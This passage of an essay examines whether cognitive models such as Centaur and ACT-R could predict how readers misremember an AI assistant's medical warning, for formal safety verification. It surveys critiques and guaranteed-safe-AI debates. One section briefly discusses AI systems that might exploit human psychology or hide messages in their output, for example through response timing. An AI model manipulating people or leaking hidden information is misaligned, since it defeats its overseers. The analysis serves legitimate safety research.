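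For the main test, Centaur was trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%. It reads the instructions and everything a held-out person has seen and done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.56 for a collection of hand-built cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. It beat the hand-built models in all but one experiment.

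Raising e to the power of minus the score turns it back into a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean):

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Hand-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The last three rows test altered or new tasks. In the second row, people chose between magic carpets in a task that Psych-101 includes only with spaceships. In the third row, they chose among three options in a gambling task that Psych-101 includes with two. Random guessing among three options would score 33%, so almost nothing the hand-built model had learned carried over. The last row tests logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. They included no hand-built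 model for comparison in that row because they couldn't see how to construct one.

These margins are real, but the comparison gives Centaur an advantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each hand-built model with one set of parameters for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers normally fit such models to each individual and test them on that person's remaining trials. Centaur can adjust to each participant because its prompt includes that person's earlier choices.

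The 14 hand-built models included prospect theory, several models of learning from reward, a linear regression and a lookup table, but no ACT-R or Soar model. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) criticise this omission in *Not Even Wrong*. They have a stake in it, since they include Christian Lebiere, who co-proposed the Common Model, and Frank Ritter, who helped build Diag. But they are right that Centaur's results don't show that it would beat an ACT-R model of the same task. Testing this would require writing an ACT-R model for each of dozens of tasks, which is the labour that a learned simulator avoids. Orr and colleagues concede that Centaur's method removes the need for a cognitive modeller.

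Centaur also predicts less about timing than an architecture does. People respond more slowly when they are less certain what to do, so Binz and colleagues used the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions to model nearly four million response times statistically. Their statistical model explained 87% of the variance, compared with 77% when they used the hand-built models instead of Centaur. But they had to fit this model to recorded times, whereas ACT-R derives a time in milliseconds from the steps it takes.

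### Whether the simulator uses the text

A model can predict that someone who has pressed J nine times in a row will probably press it again, even without information about what J does. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested Centaur on four experiments with little in the prompt except the record of choices, and it kept most of its accuracy.

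Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on altered versions of the four tasks on which it performs best. One version removed the instructions, another removed everything but the choices, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the hand-built models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't understand its instructions.

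That conclusion is too strong. Centaur did significantly worse with every altered prompt than with the original, as Liu and Ding acknowledge, so it was using some of what they removed. The false instruction to press J is also a doubtful test. The text after it shows that the person often pressed something else, so a good predictor of that person should disregard the instruction.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) provide stronger evidence. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the prompt separately. In the most telling version, they kept the choices and sentence patterns but used generic wording in place of the details of what people saw and what resulted from their choices. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and left them performing worse than chance. Shuffling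 the trials made no difference where the trials were independent, but it did where their order depended on earlier responses. They ran these tests on their own models, though several match a reproduction of Centaur on held-out people.

A simulator's use of content matters more in the painkiller case than in a gambling task. The woman has made no earlier choices about this drug that a model could extrapolate from, so a simulator would have only the words of the answer and whatever the developer knew about her.

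### Behaviour without a human record to follow

Predicting a person's next choice from their past choices is easier than generating a whole sequence of choices. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which one of two options pays off more often, and the odds reverse halfway through. A model that repeats the person's last choice will be right on most trials, because people seldom switch. If it had to generate every choice itself, it would pick one option and stay with it even after the odds reversed.

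They ran Centaur by itself on this task, feeding its own choices back into the prompt, and in some runs it never switched. Plain Llama predicted the next choice less well than Centaur but adapted to the reversal better. The comparison data came from a simple learning model, so this result by itself doesn't show how far Centaur departs from people. The researchers did have human data for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur had not been trained on that test, and it made many more errors than people do. A hand-built model was better than Centaur at both predicting and producing behaviour.

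A third task, the horizon task, produced a direct conflict with the original paper. People in this task explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur failed to reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had run the same kind of simulation and reported that Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova's group measured the share of optimal choices, while Binz's group measured total reward and a fitted exploration parameter, and neither result explains the other.

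Memory is a more serious weakness in a reader model. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind and behaves wildly implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025, reposted by Kritik Bakis) gives two of their examples. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and the testers could prompt it to respond in one millisecond.

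The digits are easy to explain, because everything in the prompt stays available to a language model. Orr and colleagues compare the prompt to an unlimited external working memory. In the painkiller case, the warning would be as available to the simulator in the evening as at breakfast. The simulator would predict forgetting only if it had learned from its training how often people forget such things. In ACT-R, the activation equations produce forgetting without any such training.

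### New tasks and new readers

Centaur's developers do not appear to have published a formal reply to these critics, but their next paper addresses the charge that the model can't be trusted beyond its training data. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks that Centaur had never trained on, it predicted responses better than its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The gain is modest, but it is hard to explain if Centaur had only memorised the experiments in Psych-101.

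The same paper gives reasons not to ask an ordinary chat assistant to play the patient. The further training that turns a language model into an assistant made it worse at predicting people in every model family tested. The loss was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, and it has grown with newer models, from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling the model about the participant, including details such as age, education and diagnosis, changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.02. It did not really help even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. A developer who tells a simulator that the reader is eighty and feverish should therefore not assume that its prediction applies to such a reader.

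Other work from 2026 also found that accuracy falls on tasks unlike the training data. Oh and Gobet found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model could match their reproduction of Centaur on held-out people, but larger models were clearly better on 18 new experiments. Only three of their fourteen trained models beat a plain 14-billion-parameter language model on those experiments, although most of the fourteen were much smaller than it. They consider such models trustworthy for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101 and "unvalidated beyond them". *Cross-Centaur* (2026), a successor trained on the same people across several tasks, improves on Centaur for unseen tasks, but by less than for tasks whose family appeared in training.

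In a more encouraging case, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulated choices to discover theories that then held for people. The paper says this probably worked because the task was close to one in the training data, participants received no feedback, and each trial was independent of the others. It recommends using human participants for tasks further from the training data, and choosing a dose ten hours after reading is much further. The training set, Psych-101, consists largely of learning and decision-making experiments, and Binz and colleagues list psycholinguistics and social psychology among the fields they still hoped to add.

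### Prediction and explanation

Even a simulator with none of these faults would not satisfy Orr and colleagues. They regard Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. They argue that ACT-R and Soar both rule out a memory that becomes easier to recall as time passes, and the reinforcement of an action that brings no reward, whereas Centaur could learn to reproduce either pattern if it appeared in the data. This is why they borrow the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase "not even wrong". If Centaur's predictions failed, the fault might lie in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the underlying network or any of 70 billion parameters, and no claim about the mind would have been refuted.

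*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) questions whether Centaur is general. It argues that Centaur has one task, finishing stories about people in experiments, and succeeds only with behaviour that can be captured in words. This limits a reader model less than a model of vision or movement, because the assistant's answer is already text.

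The argument for learned simulators is that a safety check needs a correct forecast before it needs an explanation. If a model reader's rule for forgetting is easy to inspect but wrong, a proof about that model doesn't protect real readers. Namazova and colleagues criticise Centaur, but they think an opaque simulator of people could be useful if it reproduced human behaviour faithfully. They compare it to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is useful to chemists although it doesn't model how a protein folds.

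This argument is sound, but Centaur has demonstrated the wrong kind of accuracy for this job. Its score is an average over ordinary choices, and a safety specification usually concerns rare ones. Suppose 2.45% of readers would overdose, as in the earlier calculation, and a simulator predicts 0.09%. The answer would pass a limit of one in a thousand even though the true rate was 27 times the prediction. The error would worsen the simulator's average score by only 0.058, less than half of Centaur's lead over the hand-built models. The same error could go unnoticed in an architecture scored this way, but an expert could also examine how the architecture arrived at its low prediction.

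Explanation is therefore useful for safety as well as for psychology, because it gives people grounds for trusting or doubting a forecast in cases too rare or too dangerous to test. A developer would need a trial with about 3,000 readers, none of whom overdosed, to show directly with 95% confidence that fewer than one reader in a thousand would overdose, and no ethics board would allow it. Orr and colleagues recommend that researchers improve Centaur's predictions for uses where safety and reliability are not critical. They mention medicine as a promising field, but for tailoring interventions to individuals.

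Researchers can also use each kind of model to correct the other. Binz and colleagues took an experiment in which people chose between two products using four expert ratings. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. As a formal model, this fitted the data better than the strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur. The researchers examined the choices that Centaur predicted but the new model missed, and found people siding with a better expert against the majority. When they replaced the tie-break with a weighted mix of the two strategies, the readable model fitted as well as Centaur. Oh and Gobet see this as the proper role of learned simulators. They write that such models estimate how much of people's behaviour anyone could predict, and so how much a theory is still missing, but are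 not theories in the sense that ACT-R and Soar are.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can learn a lot about Centaur without inspecting its internals. Psych-101 is public, so she can see which experiments it covers and judge how closely they resemble the text she is worried about. She can also compare the simulator's predictions with the behaviour of new people. To test the painkiller answer, she can delete the warning or move it to the ninth paragraph and see whether the predicted doses change. If they don't, she has found a fault. If they do, she has learned about only that answer, and the result may not hold for the different answers the assistant writes later.

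The auditor can also examine a simulator's internal states. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) describes two methods for this. Probing trains a small classifier to detect what information the states carry. Causal intervention alters the states to find out which of them affect the output. *Cross-Centaur* used a probe to look for a participant's willingness to take risks in a card game, including when the model had read only that person's choices in a different game. A similar probe might show that a simulator represents the fact that the two medicines share an ingredient. Showing that the predicted dose depends on this would take an intervention, and the auditor would have no guarantee that the same internal state had the same effect for another text.

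But she can't read off the simulator's assumptions and dispute them. ACT-R's decay rate of 0.5 is a claim about forgetting, and a psychologist who thinks it is wrong for elderly patients can say so and work out what would follow. Centaur's parameters are open to inspection too, but no one has stated what any of them means for memory or choice. It therefore counts as a black-box world model, Level 1 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, even though its data and code are public. Binz and colleagues themselves describe it as a black box when they use it to correct the readable model of product choice. If an auditor found that Centaur underestimated forgetting, its developers could collect more data and retrain it, but they would then have to repeat the other tests, because retraining can change unrelated predictions.

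## The case for bounding readers' behaviour instead of predicting it

ACT-R is easier to audit than Centaur but has covered narrower tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, partly because such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They write that there may be a fundamental trade-off between the two in some cases.

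The point about general intelligence applies to a model of everything people do, and a model of one decision about one drug could be much simpler. But that decision can depend on almost anything the woman with the painkiller knows or has experienced, so the simpler model's accuracy is still in doubt.

Their alternative is nondeterminism. Computer scientists use the word for a model that lists what may happen without saying how likely each possibility is. The world model would specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to show that the AI system's output is safe for every behaviour in the set. The behaviours can themselves involve chance. One reader in the set might forget the warning 10% of the time, and another 30%. If R is the set of readers, the painkiller answer x passes when

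P(overdose | x, r) ≤ 0.001 for every reader r in R

The model doesn't say how common each reader is, so one reader who exceeds the limit is enough to fail the text.

Road safety shows the appeal of bounding behaviour and the trouble with it. Suppose the designers of a self-driving car assume only that a pedestrian may run in any direction at up to 10 metres a second. After two seconds, he is within 20 metres of where he started. A car that stays out of that circle won't hit him, and its designers don't need to know where he wants to go. But a car that kept 20 metres away from everyone couldn't drive down an ordinary street. To make it useful, the designers would have to assume something narrower, for instance that people on the pavement usually stay there, and that assumption can be false.

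### Ammann's defence of over-approximation

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Critics had objected that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world. She replies that the model needs to be a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Her example is a model in which a temperature stays below 50. This bound doesn't predict the temperature, but it holds whether the reading is 20 or 49. A safety proof can use the bound if nothing dangerous happens below 50.

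Ammann uses the same idea to answer Andrew Dickson, who argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof would need complete, detailed data about the starting state of the relevant part of the world. She replies that only a model that predicts exact values needs such data. In the painkiller case, a developer wouldn't have to find out what the woman already believes about cold remedies, as long as the set included readers with every belief she might hold.

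Her most ambitious example concerns viruses. Dickson had argued that nobody could predict whether a new virus is harmful without simulating a whole human body. Ammann replies that predicting the course of an illness might require such a simulation, but ruling out infection takes less. One would only need to check every protein the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

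The virus test relies on a bottleneck, since a virus has to enter a cell before it can infect anyone. Harm from text sometimes has a bottleneck too. If the woman's cupboard held too little of the drug to hurt her, a verifier could ignore her memory. But an assistant usually can't check what is in the cupboard, and it is hard to identify a step that every harmful belief must go through before someone holds it.

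Ammann herself doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots. She considers natural language so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. She also thinks the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their combined behaviour predictable. She would rather apply it to electrical grids, supply chains and verified hardware.

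Her concession about individuals leaves some room for the painkiller case, because the specification there concerns a rate. If a million people read the answer and each has a one in a thousand chance of overdosing, about 1,000 will overdose, and luck will rarely move the total by more than about 60. But if everyone forgets faster than the model assumes, the error is in the same direction for every reader, so adding more readers doesn't average it out as it does luck.

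### Her critics' replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds had already criticised the wider programme. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he said that he likes formal verification and wants a portfolio of approaches, but that many papers claim too much for it. In a reply under Ammann's post, he complained that advocates argue the approach is feasible by pointing to closed, well-understood domains, which exclude natural language, but argue it is important by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He acknowledged that the two arguments often come from different advocates.

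His main objection is that nobody will produce over-approximations that are both sound and non-vacuous. A model in which readers may do anything is sound but vacuous, because no text could pass it. In the same reply, he calls the claim that useful versions are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration project.

Hatfield-Dodds also remarked that runtime monitoring, which Ammann recommends, would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is less convincing, because the guarantee is conditional on the world model, and a monitor checks that condition by comparing what happens with what the model allows. If they differ, the system switches to a more cautious policy. In practice, though, a reader model gives a monitor little to check. An assistant might notice a confused follow-up question, but it won't see the woman open the packet.

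Dickson doubts that anyone will get chatbots that are proven never to misinform. Part of the difficulty is deciding whose minds to model. The woman may forward the answer to her father, who takes other medicines, or someone may post half of it online. A sound set has to include those readers too, unless the specification covers only the person who asked. Dickson also portrays advocates as promising failure rates of zero. In a comment on Dickson's essay, Agustin Martinez Suñe objects that the safety specification can contain probabilities, as the painkiller limit does. That answers the criticism about zero failure rates, but a developer would still need a set of readers narrow enough to prove the probabilistic claim.

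Ammann says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology. In response, a second critic under her post asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

Another commenter answered, partly in jest, by assuming that people are psychologically safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, N. The answer builds on Ammann's proposal for stopping an AI from hiding messages in its output. If a verifier proves that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one, the AI can choose only between giving it and declining to answer, which conveys at most one bit. A person could then safely use the system N times. The commenter listed several problems, including that nobody knows a good value for N, that a thousand bits in a minute may be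 more dangerous than a thousand in a year, and that the AI could leak information through its response time.

The limit on bits involves a claim about human psychology, but it addresses manipulation rather than bad advice. If the woman asks whether she can take both medicines, a wrong "yes" is one bit long and could kill her, so the verifier would still need a way to check the answer. Uniqueness is also hard to arrange for prose, because thousands of wordings would answer her question correctly.

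Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the position paper, describes a stricter method in the same discussion. To stop an AI from making dangerous DNA, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would refuse all others. The equivalent for text is a library of approved answers that a developer has tested on people. An assistant that picked one of 1,024 such answers would convey 10 bits. This might be the safest way to answer common questions about painkillers, but the assistant could no longer write a new answer for each person.

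### A set of readers from ACT-R

ACT-R could give a more detailed answer to the question about human psychology. Neither Ammann nor her critics mention ACT-R, so the combination is an inference from two separate lines of work. To build a set of readers, a modeller would give each parameter a range instead of a single value and use the verifier to check every value in that range.

In the earlier example, the woman read the warning 100 seconds ago and again 10 seconds ago. Suppose the decay rate d can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, instead of being fixed at the usual 0.5, and everything else stays the same. This range is invented, and a real one would have to come from measurements of different kinds of reader. The last two columns give the chance that she fails to recall the warning, first without and then with the sentence about food that shares a retrieval cue with it.

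| Decay rate d | Base-level activation | Failure without the food sentence | Failure with the food sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.28 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.5 | −0.88 | 11% | 28% |
| 0.7 | −1.43 | 44% | 72% |

For the answer that includes the food sentence, the model therefore gives only a range for the chance of failure, from about 5% to about 72%. Both readings took place more than a second ago, so a higher decay rate always lowers activation, and the verifier can cover the whole range of d with a single calculation at 0.7. Other parameters are harder to handle. The worst amount of noise, for example, depends on the other values, because more noise makes failure more likely when activation is above the retrieval threshold and less likely when it is below.

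A probabilistic model that assigned equal probability to every decay rate in the range would instead average over them and give a failure rate of about 32%. That is the better forecast for a reader picked at random, if decay rates really are spread evenly. The 72% figure covers even the most forgetful reader in the set, and it doesn't depend on how many such readers there are.

A developer could also prove that one draft is more memorable than another for every reader in the set, without knowing how memorable either is. Failure lies between 2% and 44% without the food sentence and between 5% and 72% with it. These ranges overlap, so they don't by themselves show which draft is better. But in the table, removing the sentence reduces failure at each of the three decay rates. The equations imply that it does so at every rate in between, because it always adds the same 0.35 to activation.

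### When the bound is too wide

However, the specification limits the chance of an overdose to 0.1%. Suppose, as before, that a fifth of the readers who forget the warning take both medicines, as do 0.5% of those who remember it. The bound on forgetting then puts the chance of an overdose between 1.5% and 14.5%, so even the lower end exceeds the limit. The assumed rates of taking both medicines are guesses about what readers believe and do. If the developer replaced them with ranges as well, the upper end would rise further.

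If the verifier rejects the answer, the woman never learns that the two medicines share an ingredient, so on the same assumptions she has a 20% chance of an overdose, the same as someone who has forgotten the warning. Enforcing the limit would therefore block an answer that lowers the risk for every reader in the set. A developer could instead require that no reader be worse off with the answer than without it, and this answer would pass. That requirement is weak, since a badly written warning might pass too. This result also assumes that forgetful readers behave as if they had never asked. Someone who remembers the dose but forgets the warning may feel safer than someone who never looked it up, and take more.

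The bound is much wider for the decision that matters, which comes ten hours later. With a retrieval threshold of −3, one of the values used earlier for the evening, and the food sentence included, the chance of failure ranges from about 0.35% at a decay rate of 0.3 to more than 99.9% at 0.7, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Uncertainty about the threshold widens the bound even over short delays. In the 100-second example, the range grows from 5–72% to 1–93% if the threshold can also vary from −0.5 to 0.5.

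All these bounds hold only if ACT-R's equations describe the reader correctly. A range for d covers uncertainty about how fast memories decay, but not a different law of forgetting. It also doesn't cover a reader whose production rules never search memory for warnings, since she fails to use this one whatever her decay rate. If the developer leaves her out of the set, the proven bounds don't hold for her. If the developer includes her, rewording the morning's answer to make the warning easier to recall can't reduce the worst case, and the verifier will reject almost any text that relies on memory.

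Dalrymple and colleagues ask for conservative over-approximation only "if feasible", and it may often be infeasible when modelling readers. Bounding still has an advantage over fitting a single value, because an auditor can see which readers the developer has left out of the set and argue for including them. But the developer has to justify every restriction that makes the set small enough to be useful, and most of those restrictions are predictions about people.

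### Errors over a long conversation

A developer who narrows the set must also account for readers who fall outside it. The formula that Dalrymple and colleagues give for model error, (1 − ε)ⁿ, applies here if ε is the chance that a reader does something at one step that the set doesn't allow. If ε is 1%, a guarantee that the verifier has proved for 100 steps holds in reality with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the developer would have to cut ε to about one in ten thousand, which means widening the set to include stranger readers and accepting a worse worst case.

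The 37% figure is a minimum, and for readers it may be too pessimistic. It allows for a 1% risk of error at each step, even after every earlier step has stayed within the model. Readers who depart from the model once will probably do so again. If the same 1% of readers caused all the errors, conversations with the other 99% would stay within the model to the end.

Ammann suggests shortening the period that a proof has to cover. In one design she describes, a capable controller may act freely as long as the system stays in a state from which a simpler backup controller can return it to safety. The verifier then only has to look a couple of steps ahead. This could work when the woman misunderstands something and the assistant can correct her in its next message. It wouldn't help once she has closed the app, because the assistant can no longer correct her before she chooses a dose.

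## How well the architectures predict reading

The painkiller calculations all assume that the woman has read the warning and stored it correctly in memory, linked to the right cues. If she takes "contains the same drug" to describe the wrong product, ACT-R's recall equations will predict only how well she remembers her misreading. A reader model therefore also needs an account of parsing, the process by which people work out how the words of a sentence fit together.

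Researchers can't observe parsing directly, so they mostly test their models on reading times. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye-tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word and when they jump back. People slow down by tens of milliseconds at words that are hard to fit into the sentence, and a good model should predict slowdowns of about the same size at the same words.

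### Parsing as a series of retrievals

A verb often comes several words after its subject, so a reader has to remember the subject to connect the two. *Models of retrieval in sentence comprehension* (2016) describes two signs that this depends on memory. Reading tends to get harder as the distance between the connected words grows, and it also gets harder when memory holds other items like the one the reader needs.

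Lewis and Vasishth (2005), in *An Activation-Based Model of Sentence Processing as Skilled Memory Retrieval*, built an ACT-R model that explains both effects with the architecture's ordinary memory equations. The model keeps words in declarative memory and most of its grammar in production rules, since parsing is a highly practised skill. As it reads, it stores each phrase as a chunk with a few features, such as whether it is singular or plural and which other phrases it connects to. Its buffers hold only the current word, one retrieved phrase and the kind of phrase expected next, so the model has to retrieve a phrase from memory before it can attach a word to it.

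Each word goes through the same steps. The model looks up the word, and a production rule sets retrieval cues for the phrase that the word should attach to. Declarative memory returns the best match, and another rule makes the attachment. Each rule takes 50 milliseconds, so most of the variation between words comes from retrieval. Lewis and Vasishth give the times for four words of the sentence "The lawyer that the editor hired admired the writer":

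| Word | What the model retrieves | Retrieval time | Total time to attach the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | The main clause it expects to follow | 52 ms | 152 ms |
| that | "The lawyer", which the coming clause will describe | 36 ms | 136 ms |
| hired | The clause about the editor, then the word "that", which stands for the lawyer | 33 ms and 57 ms | 240 ms |
| admired | The main clause, whose subject is "the lawyer" | 78 ms | 178 ms |

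The nearest noun before "admired" is "editor", which isn't its subject. The retrieval cues specify a clause that still needs a verb. The clause about the editor already has one, so the main clause matches best. The model opened the main clause at the first word, more than two seconds earlier, and that clause's activation has since decayed. With Lewis and Vasishth's value of F, 0.14 seconds, the 78-millisecond retrieval at "admired" corresponds to an activation of 0.58, compared with 1.45 for the 33-millisecond retrieval at "hired".

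Interference arises at "hired" because two clauses still lack a verb there. Both match part of the retrieval request, so the cue they share gives each of them less activation. Suppose a retrieval normally takes 78 milliseconds and uses two equally weighted cues. If a rival phrase also matches one of the cues, the target's activation falls by 0.5 × ln 2 and the retrieval takes √2 times as long, or 110 milliseconds.

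A delay of 32 milliseconds would be harmless, but once activation includes noise, the model sometimes retrieves the rival and misreads the sentence. Suppose the assistant writes, "The syrup that the tablet replaced contains your painkiller." A reader who retrieves "tablet" at "contains" will avoid the wrong product. A developer could lower this risk by moving the subject next to its verb, and can use the model to see why that should help.

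### One set of numbers for several experiments

Lewis and Vasishth tested the model on reading data from five experiments. They took the decay rate (0.5), the strength of associations (1.5) and the duration of a production rule from earlier ACT-R work. They estimated only F from the reading data and kept it the same throughout, which left them much less room to adjust the model than fitting each experiment separately. A modeller could also change the rules, but Lewis and Vasishth argue that parsing is too fast for a modeller to add or remove one merely to improve the fit.

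The model accounted for 76% to 91% of the variance in each experiment. Those percentages describe the pattern of reading times after rescaling, so Lewis and Vasishth also compared differences in milliseconds. Some of these differences are shown below, where positive numbers mean slower reading. An "object clause" is a clause such as "who the photographer sent", which people find harder than "who sent the photographer".

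| Comparison | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Object clause instead of subject clause, at the verb inside the clause | 67 ms | 105 ms |
| The same comparison, at the main verb | −4 ms | 27 ms |
| Verb separated from its subject instead of next to it | 85 ms | 62 ms |
| Sentence that first suggests the wrong structure | 61 ms | 65 ms |
| Similar clause in between instead of a dissimilar one | 56 ms | 29 ms |
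| More words in between, in an unambiguous sentence | −44 ms | 39 ms |

The fourth row is the closest match. It comes from sentences such as "The assistant forgot the student was standing in the hallway", in which "the student" first looks like the person the assistant forgot. In the model, the correct structure decays while the reader pursues the wrong one, and retrieving it at "was standing" takes extra time.

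The last two rows show that the model consistently overestimates the effect of distance and underestimates the effect of similarity, as Lewis and Vasishth acknowledge. They suggest that people retrieve phrases more often than the model does, for instance to work out what a sentence means, and that each retrieval restores some of the activation lost to decay. The model mainly covers grammar, so it omits these extra retrievals.

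The model also explains why people can hardly understand a sentence like "The salmon that the man that the dog bit smoked tasted good." It has no record of the order in which earlier phrases arrived. Usually the cues are enough to pick out the right phrase, but here several nouns and unfinished clauses differ little except in their order. For this test, Lewis and Vasishth turned on activation noise (s = 0.3) and ran the model 100 times on each of several sentence types. It failed much more often on sentences like the one about the salmon than on equally nested ones that people find easier, such as "That the food that the medic ordered tasted good pleased her." The order of difficulty matched people's ratings, with one exception. This result probably matters most for a safety check, because here the model predicts which sentences people will misunderstand as well as which ones they will read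 slowly.

### A test against 77 comparisons

Five experiments chosen by a model's builders are an easy test of the model. Engelmann, Jäger and Vasishth (2019) used a harder one in *The Effect of Prominence and Cue Association on Retrieval Processes*. Vasishth had helped to build the model, and the three had already done a meta-analysis of 77 published comparisons of reading times, each measuring the effect of a rival noun. They then tested whether the model could have predicted the results.

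At "himself" in the sentence "The surgeon who treated Jonathan had hurt himself," the reader needs to retrieve a masculine noun in the right grammatical position. "The surgeon" meets both requirements (the experiments rely on the stereotype that surgeons are men), but "Jonathan" is also masculine and takes some activation from the gender cue. The model therefore predicts slower reading than if the patient were called Jennifer.

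The prediction reverses if the sentence ends with "herself". The surgeon is in the right position but is stereotypically male, and Jennifer is female but in the wrong position. Each matches one cue, so neither weakens the other, and noise determines which one the reader retrieves. ACT-R always returns the more active chunk, which is also the faster one to retrieve. When the two nouns have similar average retrieval times, the faster of the two retrievals takes less time on average than either would alone. If one retrieval averages 400 milliseconds and the other 420, each with a standard deviation of 75, the faster one averages about 367. If the second averages 520 instead, the faster one averages about 393. The model thus predicts faster reading with Jennifer than with Jonathan, but about half the time with Jennifer, the reader picks the wrong person.

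Engelmann and colleagues ran the model with 10,980 combinations of parameter values. It always predicted a slowdown when the right noun fitted fully and a speed-up when it fitted only partly. This is a virtue in a theory, because the data could prove it wrong, and on several counts they seemed to:

| Words to connect | Right noun fits fully (model predicts slower) | Right noun fits partly (model predicts faster) |
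|---|---|---|
| Verb and subject, matched by number | No clear effect, with a lean towards faster | Faster |
| Verb and subject, matched by other cues | Slower | No studies at the time |
| "Himself", "each other" and similar words | No clear effect | Slower |

The researchers concluded that the model did "not very well" and tried to repair it with two additions, one of which was prominence. A noun that is the subject of its own clause, or that earlier sentences were about, starts with more activation. A very prominent rival can be so active that readers retrieve it often and quickly, which turns the predicted slowdown into a speed-up. An ACT-R model of German pronouns, co-authored by Schumacher, also uses prominence, as weighted cues that affect whom a reader takes a pronoun to mean.

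The other addition lets a cue activate more than one feature. The words "each other" always refer to a plural noun in a particular grammatical position, so experienced readers may stop treating "plural" and "right position" as separate cues. Any plural noun then competes with the right one, even in the wrong position, and the model predicts a slowdown where it used to predict a speed-up. Readers of "himself" have more reason to keep the cues separate, because "herself" and "themselves" also refer to nouns in that position.

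With both additions, the model's average error fell from 18.1 to 14.5 milliseconds for subjects and verbs matched by number, from 7.0 to 5.0 for those matched by other cues, and from 12.4 to 7.5 for words such as "himself" and "each other". Part of the improvement was inevitable because the new model has more parameters and the researchers fitted them to the same 77 comparisons. They limited this flexibility by tying prominence to each noun's role in the sentence and by using the same settings for all conditions of an experiment. Even with the extra parameters, the model can't produce a pattern that an earlier experiment found among readers with low memory capacity, and Engelmann and colleagues predict that this result will not replicate.

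Removing decay from the extended model made it more accurate for two of the three groups in the table and less accurate for subjects and verbs matched by cues other than number. This agrees with the earlier sign that the original model overestimates the effect of distance. The result covers only the few seconds it takes to read a sentence, so it doesn't show that ACT-R is wrong about forgetting over ten hours.

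Some of the apparent failures may come from weak data. Engelmann and colleagues note that many of the published studies had only a 10–20% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. In an earlier eye-tracking study with 40 people, researchers found no speed-up at words such as "herself" and concluded that readers ignore nouns in the wrong position. Jäger and colleagues later repeated the study with 181 people, who read these words about 23 milliseconds faster when a noun in the wrong position matched them. This is the middle of the range that the original model predicts, but the 95% interval is wide, from 48 milliseconds faster to 2 slower.

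Cunnings and Sturt supplied data for the empty cell in the table. Their participants read about a letter that a butler "with the cup" or "with the tie" accidentally shattered. A cup can be shattered, unlike a letter, and people read "shattered" about 22 milliseconds faster when the butler had a cup. In a second experiment, the difference was 19 milliseconds. The model predicts this speed-up because readers sometimes connect the verb to the cup even though the grammar rules it out.

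These newer results support the original model on points where the meta-analysis had contradicted it or lacked data. But they are based on the total time people spent on a word, including later visits, whereas the meta-analysis used the time spent on the first visit. Both sets of results may be correct, but for different stages of reading.

### Parsing steps as memories

Lewis and Vasishth wrote their grammar rules by hand for the kinds of sentence in their experiments. A reader model for an AI assistant would need rules for anything the assistant might write. In *Parsing as a Cue-Based Retrieval Model*, Dotlačil (2021) avoids most of this work by taking the parser's knowledge from a treebank, a large collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure.

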